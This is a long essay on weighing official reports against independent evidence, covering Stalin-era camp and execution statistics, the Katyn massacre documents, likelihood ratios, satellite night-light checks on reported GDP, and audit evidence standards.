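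The archives later allowed a more direct test for military spending. Harrison concludes that they broadly confirm the rapid prewar growth in the defence burden that Bergson's accounts had shown. But the historian R. W. Davies found from them that the government had deliberately understated its published military budgets from 1931 to 1933 to influence disarmament talks in Geneva. It continued the deception in 1934 and 1935 so that the return to fairly truthful figures in 1936 would not look like a sudden jump. These years fell between 1928 and 1937, two of the years for which Bergson had made detailed estimates. His method showed well how far the economy had moved from one such year to the next, but it could easily miss what happened in between.

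### The number of Stalin's victims

Under Stalin, the Soviet government did not publish statistics on the camps, so outsiders relied on former prisoners, defectors and indirect calculations. Robert Conquest, the British historian who wrote *The Great Terror*, estimated that the camps held at least seven million people at the end of 1938 and that the regime had executed about a million in the preceding two years. Some other estimates were higher. The economist Naum Jasny used a secret Soviet economic plan, captured by the Germans during the war, to estimate a much lower figure of about 3.5 million prisoners for 1941.

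A prisoner could write truthfully about his camp and still be a poor source for the total. He knew his own barracks and perhaps a few others, and had heard rumours about the rest. A historian who multiplied such accounts by a guess at the number of camps also multiplied any error in them.

In 1993 J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and the Russian historian Viktor Zemskov published figures from the newly opened archives in the *American Historical Review*. The records showed about 1.7 million people in camps and labour colonies at the start of 1939, and roughly two million including prisons. They listed 681,692 executions in 1937 and 1938, and about 786,000 for political offences between 1930 and Stalin's death in 1953. Just over a million prisoners had died in the camps from 1934 to 1953, not counting the colonies.

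If the records were right, Conquest's estimate of the camp population was several times too high. His estimate of executions was much closer to the archival figure. Nobody disputed that the regime had killed an enormous number of people, but historians now had to ask which parts of the earlier totals had been based on evidence.

Conquest and two other scholars, John Keep and Steven Rosefielde, objected that the secret police figures were incomplete, and Rosefielde pointed out that population data implied far more deaths than the documents recorded. The figures did have gaps. They list fewer than 2,000 executions for 1940, although the secret police shot almost 22,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and other sites that spring. Camps released some prisoners who were close to death, which kept those deaths out of the camps' totals. The tables also leave out most victims of the 1932–33 famine, who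 were never prisoners.

The economic historian Stephen Wheatcroft defended the archival data in a series of exchanges with these critics. He argued that officials had compiled the figures secretly, for their own use, and that critics who suspected a second set of records had not produced one. He also insisted on counting famine deaths separately from executions and camp deaths. Most of the excess deaths of the early 1930s had occurred in the countryside, so very large population losses did not imply that the camp records had missed millions of prisoners.

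Secret records can still be false, as the invented plots in the investigation files show. Wheatcroft's argument is stronger for the number of prisoners, because the camp administration had to feed them, guard them and assign them work. A commandant who left living prisoners off his books would have received no rations for them, so he had more reason to exaggerate their number than to hide them. A critic defending an estimate of seven million would have to explain how the system kept about five million additional people supplied without leaving traces in its ordinary paperwork.

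The headcounts are probably fairly close to the truth, but the recorded numbers of executions and camp deaths are best treated as minimums. A commandant could be blamed for a high death rate, dead prisoners did not have to be counted for food rations, and a secret killing might never enter the routine statistics.

Part of the remaining disagreement was about what to count. The headcounts show how many people were in the camps on a given day, but prisoners were constantly arriving, leaving and dying. In 1997 Conquest himself was willing to work with Zemskov's totals, but noted that they implied some 14 million admissions to the camps under Stalin, plus the millions who went to colonies and settlements. Camp admissions on that scale are compatible with a camp population that never came close to seven million at any one time.

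## How source criticism weighs an official document

The historians who argued about Stalin's camps used a procedure that their profession had developed long before. Ernst Bernheim set it out in a German textbook of 1889. Langlois and Seignobos turned it into lists of questions for French students in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). Bloch's *The Historian's Craft*, written during the Second World War, paid more attention to evidence that people had left unintentionally.

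A historian who follows this procedure questions the document and its author, and also looks for independent accounts and for things the author revealed without meaning to. The Katyn massacre is a good case for testing each step because historians now know who was guilty.

In the spring of 1940, the Soviet secret police shot more than 4,000 Polish officers in the Katyn forest near Smolensk, as part of a larger killing of Polish prisoners. The German army captured the area in 1941. On April 13, 1943, Berlin radio announced the discovery of the graves and blamed the Soviet secret police. Two days later, Moscow radio blamed the Germans. The Red Army recaptured Smolensk that September, and in January 1944 a Soviet commission reopened the graves and concluded that the Germans had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941. A reader in London or Washington therefore had two official accounts, each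 from a government that had committed mass murder and had strong reasons to lie.

### Where a document came from

Langlois and Seignobos establish who wrote a document and when by comparing its handwriting, language and standard phrases with those of documents whose origin is certain. They also date a text by its contents, since the author must have finished it after the latest event he mentions. Then they look for evidence about the document in other sources. If nobody quoted a supposedly ancient charter before the seventeenth century, and the scholar who then presented it had a record of fraud, the charter is probably modern.

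Documents that turn up at a convenient moment deserve special suspicion. Bloch tells how the nineteenth-century forger Vrain-Lucas sold the mathematician Michel Chasles letters in which Pascal anticipated Newton's law of gravitation. A critic objected that the letters contained astronomical measurements made many years after Pascal's death. Chasles soon produced new letters, in which Galileo supplied the measurements. In one of these, dated 1641, Galileo complained of tired eyes, and the critic pointed out that he had been blind since 1637. Another letter then appeared, according to which Galileo had only just lost his sight in December 1641.

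The Soviet Special Commission's report on Katyn (1944) is undoubtedly authentic. Soviet prosecutors submitted it to the Nuremberg tribunal as exhibit USSR-54, and *The Truth About Katyn* is an English edition of it. The origin of the papers that the commission said it had found on the bodies matters much more than the report's authenticity.

The German-led search of 1943 had found letters, diaries and newspapers, none dated later than the spring of 1940. A body cannot have been buried before the date of the latest genuine paper in its pockets, so one genuine letter from 1941 would have disproved the German account. The commission presented a few papers with later dates, including camp receipts from the spring of 1941 and an unposted card dated June 20, 1941.

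These papers were what the Soviet case needed, but their provenance was very weak. Workers under German control had already dug up and searched thousands of bodies, and the Soviet side had then held the site for more than three months before the commission started. The secret police had also run the camps where the prisoners had lived, so they had the forms, the stamps and the prisoners' mail. Even a genuine letter from late 1940 would have proved little, because the men who had killed the addressee could have received it in the post and put it in his grave later.

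### What the author knew and wanted

Langlois and Seignobos draw only one firm conclusion about an author's knowledge, which is that his statement about a fact is worthless if he can have had no information about it. If he had some, they ask whether he was well placed to observe, whether he wrote at once and whether he was repeating somebody else. They are wary of answers given to an interrogator, because every question suggests the form of its answer. They are also wary of forms that people fill in without caring about the facts, and of large totals that nobody could have counted.

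In April 1943, when Moscow radio accused the Germans of the killings, German forces still occupied Smolensk and no Soviet investigator could examine the graves. The broadcast is therefore very poor evidence of who killed the men, but it shows that the Soviet government announced its conclusion nine months before its commission began work.

The Soviet commission on Katyn could at least see the bodies. According to *Sowiecka Komisja*, a page by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, the Soviet authorities appointed the commission on January 13, 1944. The surgeon Nikolai Burdenko chaired it, and its members included the novelist Alexei Tolstoy, an Orthodox metropolitan, a general and a senior Red Cross official. According to *Katyń* (1944), a press report from the time, the commission exhumed about 700 bodies and questioned witnesses in six days.

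Burdenko could certainly recognise a bullet wound, but the dispute was about when the men had died, which is much harder to judge from a body after several years. For the date, the commission relied heavily on the papers and on local witnesses. Langlois and Seignobos insist on judging each statement in a document separately, because the same author can be right about one thing and wrong about the next. The commission was right that the dead were Polish prisoners who had been shot, but those facts were easy to check and fitted both accounts, so they didn't support the date it gave.

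An author who knew the truth may still have wanted to hide it. Langlois and Seignobos list the usual motives for lying, such as practical advantage, loyalty to a group, vanity and the wish to please the public, and they think most official documents come from writers with an interest in deceiving. They warn readers against asking what they themselves would have gained by lying, instead of what the author thought he would gain. They also warn against looking only for personal gain, because an official with nothing to gain for himself may lie for his country or department.

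Superiors sometimes state in writing what they want official documents to show. In April 1834, before a trial of French secret societies, the politician Adolphe Thiers asked a prefect to take great care in supplying documents for it. He explained that it was most important to bring out the connections between the unrest in Paris, Lyon and Strasbourg, and the existence of a vast plot covering all of France. Bloch quotes the letter to show how officials can prepare official evidence. A historian who found the prefect's documents but not the letter might have taken them for independent proof of the plot.

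The commission's name indicated the conclusion it was meant to reach. Its full title, which the US Embassy in Moscow gave in *Investigation by Soviet authorities of the Massacre of Polish Soldiers* (1944), already attributed the shooting to "The German Fascist Invaders".

Robert Jervis pointed out that a message also shows that its author needed to send it, and Harrison applies this point to Soviet records. The Soviet government needed this report because the Germans had shown the graves to foreign experts and the accusation threatened to divide the Allies. It would have needed to answer the accusation whether or not it was true, so the need for a report shows how much the question mattered to Moscow but not who was guilty.

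A false document can still be informative if the historian knows who produced it. According to Bloch, proving that a charter of Charlemagne for the church at Aachen is a forgery only saves the historian from an error. Showing that it also came from the circle of Frederick Barbarossa, more than three centuries later, tells him something about Barbarossa's imperial ambitions. The Soviet report is similarly good evidence of what Stalin's government wanted its allies to believe in January 1944.

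### How far a report should change a reader's mind

An auditor can express the effect of an author's motives as a ratio:

P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the author would issue this report if its claim were true, divided by the probability that he would issue the same report if the claim were false. To update his opinion, the reader multiplies the odds he gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change his mind, however detailed or sincere it sounds.

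To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose an organisation claims its system is safe. If the claim is true, the organisation issues a favourable report 95 percent of the time and an unfavourable one the other 5 percent. If the claim is false, it still issues a favourable report 80 percent of the time and an unfavourable one the other 20 percent.

Suppose a report has a 95 percent chance of being favourable if the system is safe and an 80 percent chance if it is unsafe. An auditor who starts at even odds and receives a favourable report multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises his confidence that the system is safe from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. An unfavourable report is four times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe, so it raises his confidence that the system is unsafe from 50 to 80 percent.

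This is why historians pay attention to statements against interest, in which an author admits something that harms him. But such statements are rare. In the example, an auditor who starts at even odds should expect only one report in eight to be unfavourable. His conclusion also depends heavily on his starting point. If he was already 90 percent sure that the system was safe, a favourable report would take him to 91 percent, and even an unfavourable one would leave him at 69 percent.

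An apparent admission may also not be a real one. Charles IX of France claimed to have organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants, but Langlois and Seignobos read this as a false boast. They also warn that a man who speaks ill of his own city or church may be attacking a rival party inside it. And if investigators can force people to confess, innocent people will confess too, which brings the ratio back towards 1.

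In its 1944 report on the Katyn massacre, Stalin's government would almost certainly have blamed the Germans whether they or its own police had done it. The report should therefore have had almost no effect on a reader's opinion of who was guilty. A Soviet admission of guilt would have been far more informative, because it is hard to see why Stalin would have made a false one.

### Whether several sources are really one

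Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they did not copy one another and do not share a cause of error. Langlois and Seignobos compare the problem to marking exams. If two candidates who sat next to each other made the same unusual mistakes, one probably copied. Independent observers notice different things and describe them differently, so occasional agreement between two otherwise different accounts is stronger evidence than a perfect match.

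Bloch gives the example of Marbot, an officer in Napoleon's army, who claimed in his memoirs that he had crossed the flooded Danube one night in May 1809 to capture some Austrians. Two other writers, Pelet and Ségur, told much the same story. But Ségur had copied Pelet, and Pelet was a friend of Marbot's who had no doubt often heard him tell it. Military records contradict the story, since they show that the Austrian corps was still on the other side of the river and the flood had not yet begun.

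A shared questioner can make testimonies agree, just as copying can. In the trials of the Knights Templar, men from different houses of the order confessed to the same crimes when the same inquisitor questioned them, while men from the same house gave conflicting confessions when their inquisitors were different. Bloch concludes that the inquisitors had dictated the answers, which is convincing because the confessions varied with the inquisitor and not with the house.

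The illustrative ratio from above shows how much independence matters. Suppose the auditor starts at 50 percent, and ten organisations of that kind issue favourable reports about the same claim. If the reports are fully independent, he can multiply his odds by 1.19 ten times, which brings him to about 85 percent. If nine of the organisations copied the first, he should multiply only once, which brings him to 54 percent. Partly dependent reports fall somewhere in between.

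The foreign visitors' accounts of Katyn were much closer to copies of a single account than to independent testimony. From January 21 to 23, 1944, 17 foreign correspondents travelled there with Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's daughter, and John Melby, a diplomat at the embassy. Time (1944) reported that the Soviet hosts had planned to send the correspondents by car with their own food. When Harriman asked to come, the hosts provided a warm special train with sleeping berths and a dining car.

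All 19 visitors saw bodies, papers and witnesses that the commission had chosen. Melby thought the witnesses had memorised their statements, but he still found the Soviet case convincing. Harriman also concluded that the Germans were guilty, partly because the killing had been so methodical. The Cold War Radio Museum argues that she helped save Stalin's reputation by misinterpreting the evidence in her secret report.

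The ambassador then sent Washington a despatch about the investigation. An official there might have counted the commission, the newspapers, Harriman, Melby and the ambassador as five sources, although all five depended on the same exhibition.

Even enemies can repeat each other's errors. The Germans and the Soviet commission both put the number of dead at Katyn at more than 10,000, but the graves held fewer than half that many. The Soviet commission had little reason to correct the German figure, because a higher death toll accounted for more of the missing Polish officers.

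Colonel John Van Vliet, an American prisoner of war, was a better witness than Harriman in one respect. The Germans had forced him to visit the graves in 1943, and according to Time's *Eyewitness to Massacre*, he later told a US House committee that, despite his hatred of the Nazis, he had concluded that the Soviets were responsible. His main reason was that the dead men's boots and clothes showed too little wear for men who had supposedly lived as prisoners until the autumn of 1941.

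The Germans chose what Van Vliet could see, just as the Soviets chose what Harriman could see. But his conclusion went against his sympathies, while hers suited the interests of an allied government. He also relied on evidence that the Germans could not easily have faked on thousands of bodies.

### Unintended evidence and silence

The historian Marc Bloch used the phrase "witnesses in spite of themselves" for traces that people left without meaning to inform the public or later historians, including many ordinary records. Historians can use these records to check official documents. Medieval lords often declared in charters that they were freeing their serfs out of pure charity, but in many cases historians also have the bill charging the serfs for their freedom. Royal charters name the place where the king supposedly issued them, but his travel accounts sometimes show that he was several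 leagues away that day.

Bloch acknowledges that business letters and ambassadors' reports can also contain lies, but those lies were not meant to deceive historians. A lord who wanted future generations to admire his charity had no particular reason to destroy routine records such as bills.

A gap in the records can also be evidence, but only under strict conditions. Langlois and Seignobos accept an argument from silence if the author set out to record every fact of a certain kind and must have known them all, or if the fact would have impressed him too strongly for him to leave it out. The relevant records must also have survived, and the author must have been free to write. If files contain no complaints from peasants, that may only show that officials did not allow anyone to record complaints.

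Marbot's case nearly meets these conditions. When he applied for promotion in June 1809, he listed his achievements but did not mention the daring river crossing he had supposedly made the month before. An ambitious officer would hardly have forgotten it. In terms of the ratio, his silence was very unlikely if the story was true and entirely normal if it was false.

The Soviet government's silence about Katyn was similarly revealing. After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, Polish officials repeatedly asked Moscow what had happened to the missing officers. Stalin suggested to the Polish prime minister that they had escaped, perhaps to Manchuria. In 1944 the commission claimed instead that the officers had been in three labour camps near Smolensk when the Germans overran the area. If that had been true, the Soviet authorities would have known it in 1941 and had every reason to tell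 the Poles.

The strongest evidence came from the Communist Party's own archive. On March 5, 1940, the Politburo, the party's highest body, approved a proposal by the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria to shoot 14,700 prisoners of war and 11,000 people held in prisons in the annexed Polish territories. His officials were to decide the cases without summoning the prisoners or presenting charges. Stalin signed the proposal. Beria wrote it to organise the shootings, not to persuade outsiders, and it was so damaging that Soviet leaders kept it secret for half a century.

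The circumstances of its release also need examining. Boris Yeltsin's government published the documents in 1992. Foreign Policy's *The Blank Spots* (2011) recounts that his lawyers were then searching secret archives for material to help outlaw the Communist Party. He therefore had a motive to publish a document that incriminated Stalin, and conceivably to forge one. Some Russian communists still claim that the document was forged.

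Langlois and Seignobos suggest checking a suspected document against facts that a forger could not have known. Several later finds help with this check. In 1994, Ukraine's security service gave Polish prosecutors a list of 3,435 victims from prisons, a group that Beria's proposal had included alongside the prisoners of war. By then Ukraine was an independent state with its own police archives, so a forger in Moscow would have had to match records he did not control. The dates on the papers from the German search also fit the order, as do the accounts of the officers' families, who said the officers' letters stopped in the spring of 1940.

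### Reading against and along the grain

An official document may be the only surviving evidence about people who left no records of their own. Much of the evidence about peasant revolts in colonial India came from officials who had helped to suppress them. In *Elementary Aspects of Peasant Insurgency in Colonial India* (1983), the historian Ranajit Guha read these hostile reports against the grain to recover what the peasants were doing and why.

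When officials complained that a revolt was spreading like a "contagion", Guha saw evidence that peasants in different places supported one another. When they called a place a village of "dacoits", or bandits, he considered that its whole population might have joined the resistance. But some people called bandits were bandits, so a historian cannot reverse every hostile word and has to look for details, such as whom they attacked and who sheltered them, that fit one reading better than the other.

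In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler argued that historians should also follow the officials' own way of thinking. She read the colonial files of the Dutch East Indies to learn how officials classified people, what worried them and where they were unsure. For instance, they wrote at length about poor whites and people of mixed descent because these groups did not fit neatly into the categories of European and native. Reading files this way helps later readers see which statements came from the officials' own categories.

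*Declassified Documents of the GPU-OGPU of the 1920s as a Historical Source* (Senyutkina and Khristoforov, 2021) identifies the criteria Soviet police used in their 1920s surveys to assess population groups in Siberia and the Far East. The main criterion was what each group might do against the regime. A survey that lists a group as hostile is therefore good evidence of whom the police feared, but much weaker evidence of what the group's members thought.

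A reader who follows the officials' logic long enough may start to share it. Senyutkina and Khristoforov argue that information about other countries' anti-Soviet efforts justifies the secret police's activities in the eyes of a modern reader. But that information came from the secret police, who had an obvious interest in finding foreign enemies.

Both ways of reading help with the Katyn papers. The Soviet commission presented a letter from September 1940 in which a woman in Warsaw asked the Red Cross in Moscow where her husband was. The commission used the date to suggest that he was still alive that autumn. A reader going against the grain would notice that his wife had lost track of him, as one would expect if the secret police had shot him in the spring.

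Beria's proposal is more useful when read for the assumptions behind it. He described the prisoners as incorrigible enemies of Soviet power and counted them by rank and occupation, with officers, policemen and landowners in separate groups. This helps to explain why a reserve officer who worked as a doctor in civilian life could end up on the list, but it is not evidence of what any particular prisoner believed.

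### Suspicion and guesswork

Readers who learn to look for motives can easily become too suspicious. Bloch remembered a vet in the First World War who refused to believe anything in the newspapers but eagerly accepted the wildest stories from people he met by chance. Langlois and Seignobos consider extreme distrust almost as harmful as extreme credulity, and give the example of a Jesuit scholar who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks.

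Katyn shows that a source's tendency does not by itself make a statement false. The Nazi government wanted to split the Allies and was murdering millions of Jews when it accused the Soviets of the massacre. It would have made the accusation whether or not the Soviets were guilty, and they were. A sensible reader in 1943 would have given the German announcement very little weight. But he would have been wrong to treat it as evidence of Soviet innocence, because the Nazis were no less likely to make the accusation if the Soviets were guilty.

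A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to estimate the probabilities in the ratio, and nobody has a table of how often governments that have committed massacres publish reports blaming someone else. Bloch agrees that most problems of source criticism are problems of probability, but he thinks even the most subtle calculation cannot solve them. He writes that mathematicians assume fair dice, whereas in human testimony almost all the dice are loaded. He asks, for example, how anyone could put a number on a society's preference for a particular word or custom.

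Writing down rough numbers still helps the auditor see which estimate matters most. In the illustrative example, suppose the organisation issues unfavourable reports about true claims 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A favourable report then raises his belief that the claim is true from 50 percent to 52 percent, only slightly less than the 54 percent in the original example. But an unfavourable report now raises his belief that the claim is false to only 57 percent, instead of 80 percent. Before relying on an admission, he should therefore find out how often the organisation reports problems that do not exist.

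A reader can weigh the Soviet report of 1944 without precise numbers, because he can give its conclusion much weight only if he believes that Stalin might well have published a report blaming his own secret police. The value of the 1940 order depends on the chance that somebody forged it, and people judge that chance differently. Almost two decades after the order's release, more Russians blamed Hitler than Stalin for Katyn, according to Foreign Policy. In April 2010, after Russian television had shown a film about the massacre, 35 percent blamed Stalin and 18 percent blamed Hitler. A year later the figures were 34 and 24 percent.

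Experts can misjudge such chances too. *The Force of the Anomaly*, in the London Review of Books, points out that Bloch cited Hermann Rauschning's fake conversations with Hitler three times, without questioning them, in his account of the fall of France in 1940. Rauschning was a former Nazi politician, so he could plausibly have had such conversations, and what he wrote matched what many of Hitler's opponents already believed. Bloch had observed in the trenches that false news spreads when it agrees with what people are ready to believe.

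## Checking reports against evidence the reporter does not control

Historians mostly have to work with whatever evidence survives, but economists, financial auditors and weapons inspectors can often collect new evidence and compare it with what a government or company has told them. They are looking for corroboration, which is support for a claim from evidence that the party making the claim did not produce or control. Outside evaluators also look for corroboration when they run their own tests on an AI developer's model.

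Evidence the reporter does not control can change a reader's mind much more than an official report that is about equally likely whether its claim is true or false, because the reporter cannot choose what the evidence will show. But such evidence also has weaknesses. Satellites measure light rather than income, people can forge bank letters, and inspectors who sample dust in one building learn nothing about another they have never heard of.

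### Night-time lights and reported growth

Most governments compile their own growth figures and look better when those figures are high. Economists can compare the figures with evening images from American military weather satellites, which are available from 1992. Places generally become brighter as their economies grow, and a government would find it very hard to fake the light of a whole country. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) describes how analysts discard cloudy nights and temporary lights, average the rest over the year, and give each cell of about one square kilometre a brightness from 0 to 63.

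A gap between a single country's reported growth and the growth its lights imply is still hard to interpret. *Dynamics and Spatial Distribution of Global Nighttime Lights* (2013) gives two examples from a study by Vernon Henderson and his colleagues. Between 1992 and 2006, Myanmar's economy officially grew by 10 percent a year, but its lights implied only 3.3 percent. Burundi's economy officially shrank by 0.3 percent a year, while its lights implied growth of 2.9 percent. Myanmar's military government may well have exaggerated. Burundi had a civil war for most of this period, so its gap is more likely due to poor statistics than to a government understating its own growth.

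Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, therefore compared many countries over many years. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he used 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He took reported GDP from the World Bank and a rating of each country's political freedom from the organisation Freedom House. He then tested whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, his regression is:

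ln(GDPᵢₜ) = μᵢ + τₜ + β ln(Lᵢₜ) + γAᵢₜ + δAᵢₜ ln(Lᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

GDPᵢₜ is the reported output of country i in year t, L is the country's average brightness and A is its autocracy score. The country effect μ absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as how many street lamps they leave on at night. The year effect τ absorbs whatever affects all countries at once, such as the replacement of a satellite. The γ term allows autocracies to report higher or lower GDP than democracies at the same brightness, and ε is the remaining error. Because GDP and light are both in logarithms, β is roughly the percentage increase in reported GDP that goes with 1 percent more light when A is zero.

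Martinez is mainly interested in δ. Suppose A runs from 0 for a full democracy to 1 for a full autocracy. When light increases by 1 percent, reported GDP increases by β percent in the democracy and β + δ percent in the autocracy. If the same true growth produces the same increase in light in both countries, the difference must come from the reporting, and the autocracy overstates its growth by the fraction δ/β. For example, if β were 0.30 and δ were 0.105, a 10 percent increase in light would correspond to reported growth of about 3 percent in the democracy and about 4 percent in the autocracy.

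Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent becomes 2.7 percent in the official figures. Dividing an official figure by 1.35 corrects for this, so reported growth of 6 percent implies true growth of about 4.4 percent. (Subtracting 35 percent would give 3.9 percent, which is too low.) Over ten years, growth of 6 percent a year would make an economy 79 percent larger, compared with about 54 percent at 4.4 percent a year.

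The 35 percent is an average, so a particular autocracy may exaggerate much more or not at all. Light also follows growth only loosely from one year to the next. In Chan and colleagues' simplest models, which cover up to 132 countries, changes in light, year effects and a measure of political institutions together explained only about a tenth of the variation in reported yearly growth. The method can detect a pattern across thousands of observations, but an auditor could not use it to check one country's figure for one year.

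#### When the exaggeration grows

Autocracies might have a larger δ for reasons other than exaggeration, so Martinez checked whether δ grows when governments have more to gain from exaggerating. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017, revised in April 2018), describes these tests. In that version, Martinez used data from 179 countries up to 2008 and estimated a somewhat lower overstatement in the most autocratic regimes, of 15 to 30 percent.

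The excess was larger in years when growth measured by the lights was relatively low, and in the year before an election. A test based on foreign aid is more convincing. The World Bank's International Development Association gives grants and cheap loans to countries whose income per person is below a threshold. A poor country's government therefore has a reason not to look too rich until the country becomes ineligible. Among countries that were eligible at first, Martinez found the excess only after they had crossed the threshold. Crossing it does not suddenly change a country's mix of farms and factories, so the structure of the economy cannot easily explain this result.

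He also looked at the components of GDP. The excess appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information. He did not find it in private consumption, exports or imports. Household surveys provide some check on consumption, and trading partners keep their own records of exports and imports, which could contradict false figures.

Countries that subscribed to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing data showed no excess either. This is weaker evidence that the standard works, because governments choose whether to subscribe and honest governments have less reason to avoid it.

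The correction greatly changes comparisons between countries. The official figures place only 4 countries that Freedom House rated as free among the 20 fastest-growing economies from 1992 to 2008. Martinez's adjustment raises that number to 9. China's and Myanmar's economies more than tripled over the period in the official data, but grew by a factor of slightly less than 2.5 in the adjusted data.

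#### Objections to the estimate

The calculation assumes that true growth produces the same proportional increase in light in democracies and autocracies. If autocracies grow mainly through industries that emit little light, or extend electricity to poor villages more slowly, honest figures would look exaggerated. Martinez tested for differences in economic sectors, urbanisation and access to electricity, and autocracies still reported more growth for the same increase in light. These checks make this explanation much less plausible, but they cannot rule out an unmeasured difference.

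Poor statistics could also explain Martinez's result. Hu and Yao (2019), in *Illuminating Economic Growth*, use a model in which the error in official GDP can depend on a country's statistical capacity. Martinez replied that neither a country's initial income nor the World Bank's ratings of statistical capacity explained his result. Random mistakes would make the estimate of δ less precise without pushing it upwards. Statistical offices that consistently missed part of the economy could push it upwards, but only if the omissions made growth look faster specifically in autocracies.

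Chan and colleagues object that the relationship between light and GDP varies by country, depending on factors such as latitude and how people use electricity at night. When they allowed the relationship to differ by country, they got much smaller estimates of manipulation than Martinez had in 2018. However, their method can hide the kind of exaggeration he was looking for. If a government reports 1.35 times its true growth every year, the exaggeration becomes part of the estimated normal relationship between light and GDP in that country. Their smaller estimates are therefore compatible with his.

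*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares ranks to avoid assuming a particular formula relating GDP to brightness. A city that ranks fifth in reported GDP but only twentieth in brightness would count as a likely exaggerator. Ranks cannot show by what percentage a city exaggerated, and a city whose industries emit unusually little light would still look as if it had exaggerated.

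The lights data are also less precise than they look. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that most of the satellites were not built for economists, and that the data are especially risky for comparisons over time and for small or rural areas. Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson (2025), in *Lost in Translation?*, criticise economists who treat each one-kilometre cell as a separate measurement. The sensor on the older satellites took in at least about 25 square kilometres at once, so the data show light from a town in the surrounding fields too.

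This blur matters less to Martinez, who averaged the light over whole countries. The upper limit of 63 is a bigger concern, because a city centre that has reached it can grow without becoming any brighter in the data. Most of the very bright cities were in rich democracies, so the limit would make reported growth there look too high for the amount of light, which would tend to hide exaggeration in autocracies. Martinez allowed for both the limit and the changes of satellite, and still found the excess.

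Regan (2025) describes a new series of satellite night-light data for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for the brightness limit, the spread of light and the switch to newer satellites. It predicts local development in poor countries better than the uncorrected data, particularly changes over time. Repeating Martinez's test with such a series would show how much his estimate depends on the older satellites.

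Studies with newer satellite data have so far given less clear results. In *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024) covered 195 countries from 2013 to 2019. They report in the abstract that democracy reduces manipulation, but write in the introduction that political rights showed no association with it. They also found no effect of press freedom or of an independent statistical office, and caution that their results may not be causal. These results weaken the case for a general rule about autocracies, but they don't refute Martinez, because seven years is a short period for a method that needs long trends.

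#### Democracies exaggerate too

Democratic governments also want good figures, since voters tend to reward growth. Chan and colleagues found that when a democracy reported more growth than its night-time lights implied, the government tended to become more popular afterwards. Each extra percentage point was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the share of people who intended to vote for the governing party. They conclude that democracies manipulate their figures successfully.

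But growth that satellites don't detect may still be real. If a software industry makes people richer without producing more light at night, voters could reward the government for honest figures. The voting result also comes from only 89 observations. Individual cases are better evidence that democracies falsify statistics. Chan and colleagues recount that the European Union's statistical office had to declare Greece's public finance figures wrong, and that Argentina reported inflation of about 10 percent in 2011 when independent sources put it at 25 percent or more.

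An outside measurement calibrated with official reports carries over part of their error. Martinez's estimate that autocracies overstate growth by 35 percent is relative to a baseline, which he told the Harris School of Public Policy was democratic countries with reliable self-reported data. If those countries in fact overstated their growth by 10 percent, autocracies would overstate theirs by nearly 49 percent (1.35 × 1.10 = 1.485), and reported growth of 6 percent would imply true growth of about 4.0 percent.

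### The rules on audit evidence

Financial auditors usually have better outside evidence than satellite images, because a company's banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records of their dealings with it. Two standards govern much of how auditors use such evidence. AS 1105 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. ISA 500 comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose rules many other countries use.

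As a rule of thumb, AS 1105 and ISA 500 rank evidence from an independent source outside the company above evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through others, and original documents above copies. AS 1105 specifies that the independent source should also be knowledgeable, and ISA 500 states that an outside source who lacks knowledge may be unreliable. For example, a supplier can confirm what a company owes him but not whether the company is solvent.

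Auditors cannot get all their evidence from outsiders, so the standards also cover information that the company produces itself. AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether this information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also decide whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. ISA 500 has similar requirements.

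Tests of accuracy and completeness run in opposite directions. Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of its unpaid bills. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the list and looks for the suppliers' invoices. To test completeness, he starts with invoices, delivery notes or later bank payments and checks whether the debts appear on the list. If he works only from the list, he can check every line without discovering that the company left out its largest debt. Anthropic's July list of 141,006 test runs had a gap of this kind.

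Instead of checking thousands of documents, auditors can test controls, for example by finding out whether the accounting software records every delivery automatically and who can delete an entry. This can take much less work, but it is less effective against senior managers, who may be able to order employees to bypass the controls.

Outside evidence can also pass through the company before it reaches the auditor. A bank statement that the finance department forwards as a file is as reliable as one sent directly by the bank only if nobody has changed it. The PCAOB tightened AS 1105 to address this for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. An auditor who uses such electronic information must now find out where the company got it and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls meant to prevent modification.

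In October 2022, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board proposed a revision of ISA 500 that would apply one approach to all information an auditor intends to use, whatever its source. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, bias and credibility as qualities the auditor may need to consider. The change would make it harder for an auditor to accept a document merely because it has an outsider's letterhead.

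#### Management's written assurances

Near the end of an audit, managers sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded all transactions. The auditing standards AS 2805 (United States) and ISA 580 (international) require these letters but state that they cannot replace other evidence. Under ISA 580, the letters are necessary but not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover.

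A dishonest manager will usually sign a representation letter, so a signed letter is weak evidence. But signing commits him to a specific claim, which makes it harder to blame a misunderstanding later. A refusal to sign can be much more informative. Under ISA 580, an auditor must decline to give any opinion on the accounts if managers will not confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities for the accounts and for providing information.

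#### Asking the bank directly

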